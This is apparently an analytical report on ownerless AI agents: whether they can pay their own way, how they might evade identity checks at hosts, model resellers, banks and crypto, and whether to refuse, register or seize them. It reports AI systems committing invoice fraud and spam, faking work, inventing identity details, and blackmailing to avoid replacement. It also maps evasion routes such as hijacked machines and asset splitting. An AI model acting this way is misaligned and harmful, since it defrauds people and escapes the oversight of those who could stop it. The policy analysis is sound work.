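An AI agent costs money for every hour it runs. Its owner usually pays, and can stop the agent by closing an account. A self-sovereign agent pays its own bills, so it no longer needs a sponsor who could switch it off. But it still has to deal with clients, payment firms and sellers of computing power, and any of them could ask for its binding to a responsible owner. The fourth premise, that someone acts when a binding is missing, depends mainly on these firms.

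### The cost of staying in business

Qu and colleagues write the break-even condition for such an agent as:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a week. The costs are inference (running the model), outside tools, rented servers and storage, transaction fees, and the computing wasted on failures and retries.

Suppose an agent designs brochures for small businesses. It runs an open-weight model on one data-centre chip, which rents for $1.50 an hour, or $36 a day. It also spends $4 a day on tools such as stock photographs. It attempts one job a day, and clients pay $200 for each job they accept. That is the median price of the freelance projects that Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues collected for *Remote Labor Index* (2025). The freelance platform keeps 10%. If clients accept two of the week's seven jobs, the agent's weekly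 accounts look like this:

| Item | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Two accepted jobs | $400 |
| Inference | Nothing extra, because the agent runs the model on its own server | $0 |
| Cloud | Server time for the two accepted jobs | $72 |
| Tools | Tools for the two accepted jobs | $8 |
| Transactions | The platform's 10% | $40 |
| Retries | Server time and tools for the five rejected jobs | $200 |
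| Surplus | | $80 |

The tool costs, platform fee and pace of work are invented, and small changes could turn the agent's profit into a loss. If clients accepted only one job a week, the agent would lose $100. If the chip cost $2 an hour, the agent would lose $4 a week even with two accepted jobs. Most of its spending goes on work that nobody pays for, so a higher success rate would help it more than cheaper tools.

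The surplus also determines how fast the agent can multiply. Qu and colleagues' persistence condition is that new copies start faster than other people remove old ones (λ_spawn > λ_takedown). If a new copy needs $280 to cover its first week of server time and tools, the brochure agent can afford one every three and a half weeks. Its line would die out if hosts removed each copy sooner than that on average. With a surplus of $560 a week, it could start a copy every three and a half days, and hosts would have to remove copies seven times as fast. Even a modest rise in an agent's costs can therefore give investigators much more time.

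### Success on freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is the best available measure of whether agents can do work that people pay for. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had completed, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the freelancer's. The agent's score is the share of projects on which the judges find its work at least as good as the freelancer's and think a reasonable client would accept it.

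The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. By mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put the best score at 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, about twice that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Qu and colleagues relied partly on the 2.5% figure, now badly out of date, when they judged in April that agents could not yet earn a steady income.

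This table shows an agent's expected earnings per attempt after a 10% platform fee. An agent that spends more than this per attempt will lose money in the long run.

| Best score | Median project ($200) | Mean project ($632.60) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (October 2025) | $4.50 | $14 |
| 15.8% (mid-2026) | $28 | $90 |
| 41.3% (November 2026) | $74 | $235 |

The Center for AI Safety let most models spend up to $50 on a project, and Fable 5 up to $150. If Fable 5.2 spent $150 on every attempt, it would lose about $76 on each project at the median price but make about $85 on each project at the mean price. Its actual costs may be lower, since $150 was the limit for an earlier, more expensive model. The last column assumes that agents do as well on expensive projects as on cheap ones. The centre found that success rates did not fall on projects that took people longer, which gives this assumption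 some support.

So in about a year, freelancing has gone from hopeless to plausible for an agent that gets a steady supply of suitable work. But agents in the index are given their projects, while a real agent would have to find clients. It would also start with a new account and no track record, whereas the freelancers Mazeika and colleagues recruited had completed 89 earlier jobs on average. The index also leaves out projects that require dealing with people during the work. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that such self-contained tasks cannot show that AI could take over a whole job. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, none met its standard for an employee.

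Agents may also be poor judges of their own work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to replace human judges. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had passed about 6%. In one project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to model a bathroom in 3D but used an image generator to fake a picture of it. An agent that cannot spot such failures would send them to clients and lose later jobs because of bad reviews.

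### Agents with real money

In April, Qu and colleagues complained that no good benchmark measured both what agents earn and what they spend. Several tests since then have given agents real money or a real shop and measured at least some of their earnings and some of their spending.

In December 2026, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI by having it run businesses, published *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test in which AI models choose their own business ideas and compete to make the most profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and that all 15 lost money.

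| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

These losses do not include the cost of running the models. GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent little and sold nothing. Even the businesses that found customers lost money. One printed funeral programmes on the day of the order, took in $338 and lost $503.

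The test may underestimate the models' ability to earn money, because few new businesses make a profit in three days and the rules banned unsolicited sales messages. But it also made earning easier by giving each business an American bank account, a debit card and a way to take card payments, all of which an ownerless agent would struggle to get.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a cruder test that did count the cost of running the models. Seven agents each got $300, an unlocked computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. Almost all of them chose to be inactive for most of the 72-hour test. Together they earned nothing, spent about $360 on purchases and used about $2,800 of inference, or about $133 of inference per agent per day. That is more than three times the brochure agent's entire daily budget for its server and tools.

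Longer trials have not gone much better. An AI called Mona runs a café in Stockholm that makes fewer than ten sales on most days. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that on many of those days the model costs at least as much to run as the café takes in. Andon Labs' AI-run shop in San Francisco was also losing money, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

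Agents do better in some simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra finished a simulated year of running a vending machine with an average of $15,514.70 in the bank. Models did less well in *KiranaBench* (2026), where they managed a simulated neighbourhood shop for 30 days. This test is perhaps more relevant because it includes open-weight models such as Gemma 4 and gpt-oss, which an ownerless agent could run for itself. A simple scripted program earned 103,434 rupees, while the best model averaged about an eighth of that. Two models, including gpt-oss, did worse than a shop with no manager because they kept buying stock they could not sell.

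None of these tests shows an agent earning enough from real customers to cover all its costs. But Qu and colleagues point out that an agent needs to be profitable only in one narrow line of work, or only some of the time. They cite a developer's report of an agent that wrote over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, which would not quite pay for the brochure agent's server. The average result also matters less for software than for people, because if one agent in a thousand found a profitable niche, it could copy itself while the other 999 ran out of money.

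### Competition, crime and hired people

Copying would soon make a good niche less profitable. In Hyperdimensional, Ball predicts that self-sovereign agents will compete for gig work until it pays only "subsistence". The brochure agent breaks even when a job pays about $156. A better agent with the same costs, whose clients accepted 41.3% of its jobs, would break even at about $108. At that price, the brochure agent would lose $86 a week. Cowen and Pearson add that agents would compete for computing power and drive up its price.

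Ball expects many agents to turn to crime because it sometimes pays better. He suggests that, besides stealing and hacking, an agent could cheaply search existing data for evidence of affairs and other secrets to use against people. Qu and colleagues think that even an agent created for a harmless purpose might drift into spam or phishing if it learned that they made more money.

The Bottleneck Labs test offers some evidence for this. After email providers blocked Qwen 3.8 for sending too many messages, it sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it had not done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and spammed them. Nobody had told either model to break the law; their instructions were only to make money. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices immediately, so the test does not show whether the fraud would have made money.

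Ball's argument has a gap, because agents would compete in crime too. If a thousand agents sent the same false invoices, people would soon learn to ignore them. Fraud victims also complain, so a criminal agent is easier to notice than one that designs brochures. Ball is very unsure how many self-sovereign agents there will be and how much crime they will commit.

Agents can also hire people. Qu and colleagues mention RentAHuman, a website where agents pay people to do physical tasks. Andon Labs' AI-run shop in San Francisco has two human workers, but PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* notes that Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their wages. If an ownerless agent ran the shop and stopped paying them, the workers would have nobody to sue.

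Like people who lend their names, hired workers could help an ownerless agent avoid checks and later help investigators trace it.

### Identity checks at the points of sale

An ownerless agent has to earn money, then use it to buy computing power. The firms it deals with vary widely in how thoroughly they check identity.

| Point of sale | Usual check today | Legal duty to check | What a refused agent could still use |
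|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud servers | Email address, phone number and payment card | No general duty in the United States or the European Union | Hosts that accept cryptocurrency, hijacked machines or private hardware |
| Closed models | Account and payment details, with more checks for some sensitive uses | No general duty in the United States or the European Union | A reseller, another provider or an open-weight model |
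| Bank accounts and cards | Verified name, date of birth and address | Yes, under money-laundering laws in most countries | Cryptocurrency or another person's account |
| Cryptocurrency | None for a private wallet; checks much like a bank's at most large exchanges | Exchanges only | Direct trades with other holders |
| Freelance platforms | Identity and tax details, often before the first payment | Partly, under tax law | Its own website or clients who pay it directly |

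**Cloud servers.** A host that accepts payment cards relies largely on the bank's check of the cardholder. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud firms to verify their foreign customers, but it appears not to have issued a final rule. Large firms often make new customers apply before renting powerful chips, mainly to prevent fraud and manage supply. An agent whose application is rejected can try a smaller host, and Qu and colleagues note that some cloud services already accept cryptocurrency.

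*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes a market in which chip owners would list their chips on a blockchain, agents would bid for computing time using their own wallets, and a program would match the two and release the payment. No human seller would see the order, so nobody could refuse it unless the program's designers had included a check. Including one would be easy, but Xu's aim is to free agents from depending on humans.

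The brochure agent needs only one chip, so a rule like Ball's against anonymous large-scale cloud accounts would probably not affect it.

**Closed models.** An agent that rents a closed model depends on a company that can read its requests and cut it off. Anthropic, for example, keeps Fable users' data for 30 days by default to monitor safety. If the provider closes the account, the agent still has its script, notes and wallet, but it loses the model that worked out what to do next. It can recover only if somebody, or the agent itself, has already programmed a fallback.

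An ownerless agent might fall back on a reseller such as OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models and, according to Qu and colleagues, accepts cryptocurrency. The model's developer may then know the reseller but not the reseller's customer. A developer that wanted to find ownerless agents would therefore need its resellers to check customers' identities too.

No provider can withdraw an open-weight model. If the agent runs it on a rented server, the host can still shut the server down, though it usually sees much less of what the agent is doing than a model provider would. The agent also has to pay rent every month, so a host that starts requiring credentials will eventually ask the agent for them. On private hardware there is no host, and the only remaining checks would be on the agent's income. The agent then needs only electricity and an internet connection, which somebody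 else may unknowingly be paying for.

An agent that lost access to a closed model would probably earn less, even if it had an open-weight one in reserve. If the replacement cut the share of jobs that clients accepted from 41% to 15%, the brochure agent would go from a surplus of about $240 a week to a loss of about $90.

**Bank accounts and cards.** Banks have the strictest checks. American banks must collect a customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and verify the customer's identity. An agent could not pass these checks honestly on its own, but a person or shell company can front for it. Xu therefore goes too far in considering such requirements insurmountable for an agent without legal status.

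Banks must also report suspicious activity to the authorities. This matters for the fourth premise because a host that turns an agent away has no similar general duty to report it.

Some websites ask for personal details but don't verify them, so the outcome depends on the agent's honesty. Faisal reports that in the Andon Labs test, Gemini 4 Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms, while Claude Fable 5.2 refused to do so, calling it "a false statement about identity".

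A cryptocurrency wallet requires only a pair of cryptographic keys, which an agent can generate in a moment. x402, a new payment system, lets an agent pay websites from its wallet. The website responds to the agent's request with a price, the agent signs a payment, and the website delivers the page or service. Neither side needs an account. The Agent Payments Protocol requires a user to sign a mandate, so it would not work for an ownerless agent.

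Paying in cryptocurrency is poor evidence that an agent is ownerless. Xu notes that card processors charge about 30 cents plus a percentage on each payment, so using a card to pay a tenth of a cent for one answer from a model is uneconomic. Many agents with owners will therefore have good reason to use cryptocurrency wallets.

In the United States and the European Union, exchanges that swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money have to identify their customers. An agent can avoid exchanges if its clients pay in cryptocurrency and its host accepts it. Cowen and Pearson think an agent can't freely spend wealth held this way, because humans sell the hardware and energy it needs through channels the law can reach. The money may also be easier to control than the wallet, because many payments use stablecoins, tokens designed to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. The companies that issue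 the largest stablecoins can freeze the tokens in a particular wallet.

Hadfield and colleagues warn that strict limits on agents' access to ordinary payments could push them towards cryptocurrency. They consider wider know-your-customer checks onerous and hard to apply uniformly, and suggest that developers train models not to use cryptocurrency without a human's explicit instruction. Fable 5.2's refusal to invent a birth date suggests that a model can follow such a rule. This training would do little about people who release agents on purpose, since they can retrain an open-weight model to ignore the rule.

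**Freelance platforms.** Large platforms commonly verify freelancers. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, recruited freelancers from verified accounts on Upwork. European Union tax rules also require platforms to collect and check details such as a seller's name, address and tax number, which makes it hard for an agent to be paid in its own right.

A refused agent could sell from its own website instead, but it would still need to attract customers. All 12 sales in the Andon Labs test came through Google's advertising service, and Google verifies many of its advertisers. The agent could also look for clients who pay in cryptocurrency and ask no questions, but such clients are much rarer, and some will want it to do something illegal.

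An ownerless agent would probably find it easier to spend money anonymously than to earn it, because it can stay with one careless host for months but needs new clients every week. A freelance platform that asked for bindings to owners could cut off most of the brochure agent's income, whereas a single host that did so would only make it move to another host. Few proposals for binding agents to owners pay much attention to freelance platforms, although these platforms already have much of the information a check would require.

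## Whether to shut out, seize or register agents found without an owner

Once an ownerless agent is found, lawful businesses could refuse to serve it, a court could take its money, or a registry could admit it to the market under its own name. These proposals differ partly because their supporters disagree about how agents would respond to each one.

Two invented agents help compare these options. The furniture shop's bookkeeping agent has harmed nobody and rents servers with money the closed shop left behind. The other escaped from its developer and runs copies of itself on rented and hijacked machines. It has taken $60,000 from small firms with false invoices. It holds $40,000 of this in stablecoins, which the issuing company can freeze, and $20,000 in a cryptocurrency that nobody can freeze.

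### Refusing to serve them

Rajagopalan would treat an agent that cannot show a registration much as the law treats a ship without a flag. In a passage that Cowen and Pearson quote, she calls such an agent a "stateless vessel, presumptively unlawful", which every compliant provider may refuse. Nobody would have to prove harm, because "statelessness itself triggers enforcement". An owner who had forgotten to register an agent could quickly do so, but an ownerless agent has nobody to register it.

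Registration is one of six layers in Rajagopalan's scheme, alongside identification, verification, financial responsibility, lifecycle traceability and suspension, according to her abstract on Marginal Revolution. She takes them from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and motor carriers. The layers are meant to make a human responsible for each agent again, so the scheme does not accommodate an agent that stays ownerless.

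Refusal works only if ownerless agents need things that law-abiding firms sell, and if enough of those firms turn them away. But if refusal is optional, a host can still choose to sell to an unregistered customer. Arbel and colleagues would therefore require counterparties to verify credentials, and make those that don't share liability for the harm an agent causes. Cowen and Pearson suggest that anyone who deals with an unregistered agent could be liable for its conduct.

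Suppose a host makes $10 a month from each server it rents out, and each month one unregistered agent in 5,000 causes $100,000 of damage. If the host had to pay for the damage, each unregistered customer would cost it an average of $20 a month, so it would lose money by serving them at the normal price. It might turn them all away, or it might charge them $25 a month more. Liability would then work like a tax, which a profitable criminal agent could afford more easily than a hobbyist could.

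A US Senate bill, S. 5051, would instead give owners a good reason to register. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that large platforms would have to let users delegate their access to AI agents and make their services work with registered ones. Companies that provide agents would register with the Federal Trade Commission and certify that they meet duties on data use, privacy and security. An ownerless agent might have no provider to register on its behalf.

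The strongest objection to excluding ownerless agents is that it moves them elsewhere without stopping them. Cowen and Pearson warn that unregistered agents might trade on the dark web, build a parallel economy or operate from countries with weaker rules.

While few owned agents carried a link to their owner, presuming that agents without one were unlawful would also mostly affect agents that had owners. Compensating those owners would be fair, as the law of the sea does for ships boarded on unfounded suspicion, but hosts would be slower to refuse any agent if they had to pay the compensation.

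### Registering agents that have no owner

In Hyperdimensional, Ball argues that banning all self-sovereign agents would probably make matters worse, because more of them would turn to crime if they could not work in the lawful economy, much as the War on Drugs worsened many of the harms of the drug trade. He would give them their own persistent identifiers and let the law-abiding ones trade. Authorities would blacklist agents that committed crimes and freeze their assets.

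Ball would still keep ownerless agents out of some markets. He suggests limits on buying real estate and on operating physical equipment, so that an agent could not buy up the houses on a street and bulldoze them. An agent able to drive a bulldozer would have permission to do so only if it were connected to a responsible human.

Ball leaves open whether an identifier should attach to one running instance or to a whole model family. If it attached to the family, enough crimes by some copies would get every self-sovereign copy blacklisted. He thinks this collective punishment might encourage the AI systems that help to build new models to align them well. It would also punish harmless agents for crimes that other copies committed. Anyone who wanted to shut down a rival's open-weight model could run some copies and have them commit enough crimes to trigger the blacklist.

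If every agent must have an owner, investigators should look for agents without one. Under Ball's rule, an agent can lawfully have no owner, so investigators should look for missing registrations instead. A register would need to mark ownerless agents clearly, because a shop that sees a valid credential may otherwise assume that somebody will pay if things go wrong.

Allowing ownerless agents to register need not weaken detection of the dangerous ones. Take the earlier example of 10 million agents at 99.99% coverage, where about 1,000 owned agents and 90 ownerless ones had no binding. Suppose 60 of the 90 are harmless and 30 have escaped or been released to do harm. If the 60 registered, the chance that an unregistered agent was ownerless would fall from about 8% to about 3%. But the chance that it was one of the 30 would rise from 2.8% to 2.9%, and investigators would have 60 fewer agents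 to look into.

The main danger is that people would use the new category to escape their responsibilities. A firm that expected its sales agent to break the law could declare it independent, keep buying its services cheaply, and leave the victims with nobody to sue. Hadfield and colleagues similarly worry that people might use legal personhood to offload liability onto an agent. A registry could reduce this temptation by making ownerless status more restrictive and more expensive than having an owner, and by holding whoever launched an agent liable for some years afterwards.

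Ball's argument also assumes that an agent can earn enough from lawful work to cover its costs, which no test had shown as of 2026. If it cannot, permission to do such work will not keep it out of crime.

### Holding an agent's assets as security

Under maritime law, a court can compensate victims even when nobody can find a ship's owner. It can arrest the ship, sell it and use the proceeds to pay the people the ship has harmed. Rajagopalan notes, in a passage Cowen and Pearson quote, that this worked even when the owner was "insolvent, beyond the jurisdiction, or unknown".

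An AI agent makes poor security for a claim by comparison. Anyone can download an open-weight model for free, so a court would raise almost nothing by selling an agent's software. It would have to take the money or prepaid computing time under the agent's control instead. An agent cannot legally own anything today, so that money belongs to somebody else, such as the furniture shop's creditors or the victims of a fraud, and the court would have to work out whose it was before paying anyone.

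Cowen and Pearson explore, without recommending, a law that would let untethered agents own assets and require them to hold a minimum amount. They base the idea on capital rules for banks, which make a bank more careful because it loses its own money first when a bet fails. The requirement would work the same way only on an agent that has a lasting identity and values money, and only if a legal system could take that money away.

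The amount matters because a penalty cannot deter an agent with more than it has to lose. Suppose an agent is considering a fraud that would earn it $20,000. If it gets caught, it returns the $20,000 and forfeits its deposit. If it cares only about expected profit, the fraud stops being worthwhile when

deposit > gain × (chance of escaping ÷ chance of being caught)

The brochure-designing agent had a surplus of $80 a week, so it would take a long time to save most of these deposits:

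| Chance of being caught | Deposit needed | Time for the brochure agent to save it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | About $2,200 | About 28 weeks |
| 50% | $20,000 | Nearly 5 years |
| 10% | $180,000 | About 43 years |

Better tracing would therefore allow a smaller deposit to deter fraud. Without it, a deposit large enough to do so would also keep out most honest agents. Cowen and Pearson likewise argue that an 80% capital requirement for banks would push much lending to less regulated firms.

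The table also illustrates a paradox that Cowen and Pearson identify. Unless somebody lends it the money, an agent that must post capital before it registers has to earn that capital outside the system, which shows that it can survive without registration. They still expect most agents to register, because money held outside the system is hard to use for buying property or enforcing contracts. A registry could reduce the problem by giving new agents a provisional registration with very low spending limits and holding back part of their earnings until they had saved the deposit.

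Insurance could also address this problem, with an insurer supplying the capital and the agent paying a premium. Agents might have to be insured before they could buy computing power. If an agent had a 1% chance each year of causing a $180,000 loss, its premium would be at least $1,800, which is less than half of the brochure agent's yearly surplus of $4,160. But insurers set premiums largely by past claims. An agent that could abandon its identity after a claim and return under a new one would avoid the higher premiums, so insurers might have to charge every new agent as if it were a bad risk.

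Fining a registered agent runs into what Cowen and Pearson call the incidence problem, the gap between what makes a decision and what the law punishes. A model's weights, program and notes together produce the decision, but the fine falls on a registered account. If an agent splits its money evenly across five registrations, it loses only a fifth when a court empties one of them. It could also leak its signing key, so that a signature no longer showed who had acted. Cowen and Pearson would therefore try to make it as hard as possible for an agent to operate outside a single legal identity.

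Even a well-aimed fine might not deter an agent, which could come to treat it as the price of some kinds of harm. The agent might also rewrite its own instructions to ignore such threats, though the fines would leave it less money for its other goals. Cowen and Pearson expect capital requirements to restrain agents that are already mostly law-abiding, but not malicious ones.

Compensation seems the better reason to require capital because it depends less on an agent's psychology. It requires only that the money exists and a court can seize it. Compensation also has limits, since no payment can make a patient's published psychiatric records private again.

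### Whether a lawful way to survive makes agents safer

Salib and Goldstein, two of the three scholars behind the A-corp, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that an agent with its own goals would be extremely dangerous if it had no rights. As Cowen and Pearson summarise the argument, such an agent has no lawful way to pursue its goals, and any human who catches it acting unlawfully has a reason to shut it down, so its best strategy is to disempower or destroy humans first. A right to own property would give it something to gain from peace with humans.

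If an agent expects anyone who finds it to shut it down, hiding is better for it than coming forward, even if hiding rarely works. If registered agents had a 90% chance of being left to run, hiding would be better only if it worked more than 90% of the time. This simplified comparison assumes that the agent wants to keep running and believes the offer of registration.

There is a little evidence that models try acceptable routes first. Cowen and Pearson note that when Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in a test to avoid being replaced, the testers had designed the scenario so that its preferred approach, pleading by email, was unavailable. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is evidence against this. OpenAI's agents were not trying to preserve themselves, and they could have reported that a task was impossible. Having a lawful option did not prevent the attack, so a lack of rights can explain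 only some of the harm agents do.

Property rights might also favour the wrong agents. Suppose two agents each start with $10,000 and earn 10% a month on whatever they invest. One reinvests all its earnings, while the other reinvests half and spends the rest on useful work that brings in no money. After three years, the first has about $309,000 and the second about $58,000, although neither has broken any law. Cowen and Pearson fear that the most ruthless agents would end up with most of the money, and that others would copy them to keep up.

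Reputation may be a partial check, because wealth usually depends on repeated dealings and a cheat loses customers. Hadfield and colleagues suggest limits on the kinds of transactions agents may make, and procedures for freezing accounts linked to rogue agents. A cap on an ownerless agent's total wealth would address the problem more directly, provided the agent could not spread its money across several identities.

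Threatening to shut down every agent that breaks a rule has risks. Cowen and Pearson point out that an agent which has already broken the rule has nothing left to lose, whereas one facing a fine can still expect a future inside the system. Repeated shutdowns might also select for agents that hide well, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. If a shutdown order removed 990 of 1,000 copies, and the other ten survived because they were better at hiding, their descendants would be harder to remove. These risks are a good reason to punish minor offences lightly, but not to leave a dangerous agent running.

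### Company status in Argentina and bans in American states

On 29 May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill that would let AI agents run companies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* that such a company could sign contracts and hold assets, and that human shareholders would be optional. Under the bill, an ownerless agent could have run a company that nobody owned.

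President Javier Milei defended the plan in the Financial Times, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari replied there (Buenos Aires Herald, *Milei, Harari clash over 'non-human companies' as Argentina pushes AI legal framework*). Harari objected that fear of prison restrains human executives, while an AI system might take risks and exploit loopholes without that fear. Countries could end up with powerful organisations and no human decision-maker to hold responsible.

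Milei answered that courts cannot jail ordinary companies either, so they punish them by taking their money or dissolving them. He argued that an agent that valued its survival or resources would fear bankruptcy and liquidation. He added that people look for loopholes too, and nobody abolishes corporations because of it. He thought that autonomous AI organisations might appear with or without a law, and that legal status would give authorities clear powers over them.

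The threat of dissolving a company works because its employees and shareholders would lose money, so they try to keep it out of trouble. Milei's comparison leaves this out. If nobody owns or manages an AI-run company, the threat works only if the agent depends on that particular company. Cowen and Pearson suspect that an agent facing liquidation might take whatever resources it could and leave.

Arbel and colleagues think Milei's instinct is right but that the bill lacks the mechanisms it needs. Article 14 requires an automated company to disclose its automation in its charter and include "Automatizada" in its name, which they say labels the company without restraining it. The company would have to pay for harm its agents caused, but the bill has no registry of keys or requirement to disclose owners that would help a victim find out which company's agents were responsible. They think this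 omission makes Harari's objection strong, and that registration, disclosure and revocable credentials would answer it.

The original draft relied on humans more than Milei's pitch suggested. According to Stanciuc, even its most autonomous kind of company needed a human legal representative for acts that require a person's signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. Neither is clearly an owner by the tests of responsibility and control, because the representative may be unable to stop the agent and the promoter's liability may not extend to harm the company causes years later.

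The Senate committee resumed its debate on 11 August (Ybarra, *Senado*, 2026), and by 20 August the government had agreed to change the bill. *Reformar las reformas* (El Día, 2026) reports that Patricia Bullrich, who leads the ruling party's senators, promised that every automated company would need someone responsible for it, which would rule out companies with no human involvement.

Bullrich spoke of responsible human beings, but also said that the company's administration would need at least one legal person able to control the automated systems. A legal person can be another company, so unless the wording of that change requires the chain of responsibility to end with a human, one automated company might be able to answer for another.

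The proposal was still a bill in late September, when ABC Color published a report by the news agency EFE, *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026). The experts EFE consulted called the proposal a leap into the void that would make Argentina a laboratory of artificial impunity. If senators adopt Bullrich's change, the bill would be much closer to the A-corp and would not provide for agents without an owner. In July, Delaware introduced a proposal for an "Artificial Intelligence Company", which Hadfield and colleagues describe as similar.

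Some other American states have moved in the opposite direction. Idaho has a law against AI personhood. Senator Nichols defended it in an email, quoted in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, arguing that AI personhood would undermine natural rights and cause confusion by giving machines the same standing in court as humans or corporations. In Utah, Representative Brooks told legislators that "a person is a person, and a tree is not". Ohio's House Bill 469, quoted in the Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (2026), would deny AI systems any form of legal personhood and declare that they are not conscious.

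These laws and bills only partly address Milei's argument. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, separates instrumental reasons for legal personality, such as accountability and administrative efficiency, from inherent ones, such as moral worth. Brooks and Nichols mainly reject inherent reasons, while Milei relies on instrumental ones. Chesterman finds neither kind sufficient yet. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) would stop looking for a single definition of personhood and treat it as a bundle of obligations that society could assign where accountability required them.

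A ban on AI personhood prevents people from escaping liability by blaming a machine, but it does not help a victim when the machine has no responsible owner. It also may not stop agents from running companies. If Bayern is right that software can already run a company with no human members, the legal person is the company, and a law about AI systems might not apply to it. Rajagopalan opposes relying on personhood because, by itself, it would supply a name for a lawsuit but no representative, no assets and no way to make the agent stop.

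### Two agents under each rule

| Rule | The bookkeeping agent | The escaped agent |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful firms refuse to serve it | It stops when its prepaid server time runs out | It loses its rented machines but keeps the hijacked ones |
| It may register without an owner | It could keep working, but has no client | It would probably stay away, or apply through a new copy with no record |
| It must post capital | It has no money of its own to post | It could post stolen money unless the registry asked where the money came from |
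| A court takes its assets | The shop's creditors get their money back | Victims recover up to $40,000 of their $60,000 |
| It may run a company | A buyer could put it in a company and become its owner | A court could dissolve the company, but the copies would continue |

A ban on AI personhood would rule out a company that belonged to the agent itself, and would otherwise change little for either agent.

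The bookkeeping agent needs an owner or an orderly shutdown, and punishing it would achieve nothing. Its host could pause it and keep its files for perhaps 90 days while the issuer contacted the shop's former owner. The files may include accounts that creditors or the tax office need, so deleting the agent and its files at once could do more harm than the agent has done. Registering it as ownerless would be worse than pausing it, because it would keep spending other people's money on the books of a shop that no longer exists. Ball's proposal suits agents that somebody released to support themselves, but is little use for abandoned ones.

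None of the rules fully stops the escaped agent, but refusal and seizure help most. If hosts refused it first, it might detect that investigators had found it and exchange its stablecoins for something nobody can freeze, so it would be better to freeze the $40,000 first, then have the hosts save copies of the evidence and cut off the rented machines at the same time. Investigators would still have to find the owners of the hijacked machines and persuade each of them to remove the agent, and a single copy left running could start the fraud again.
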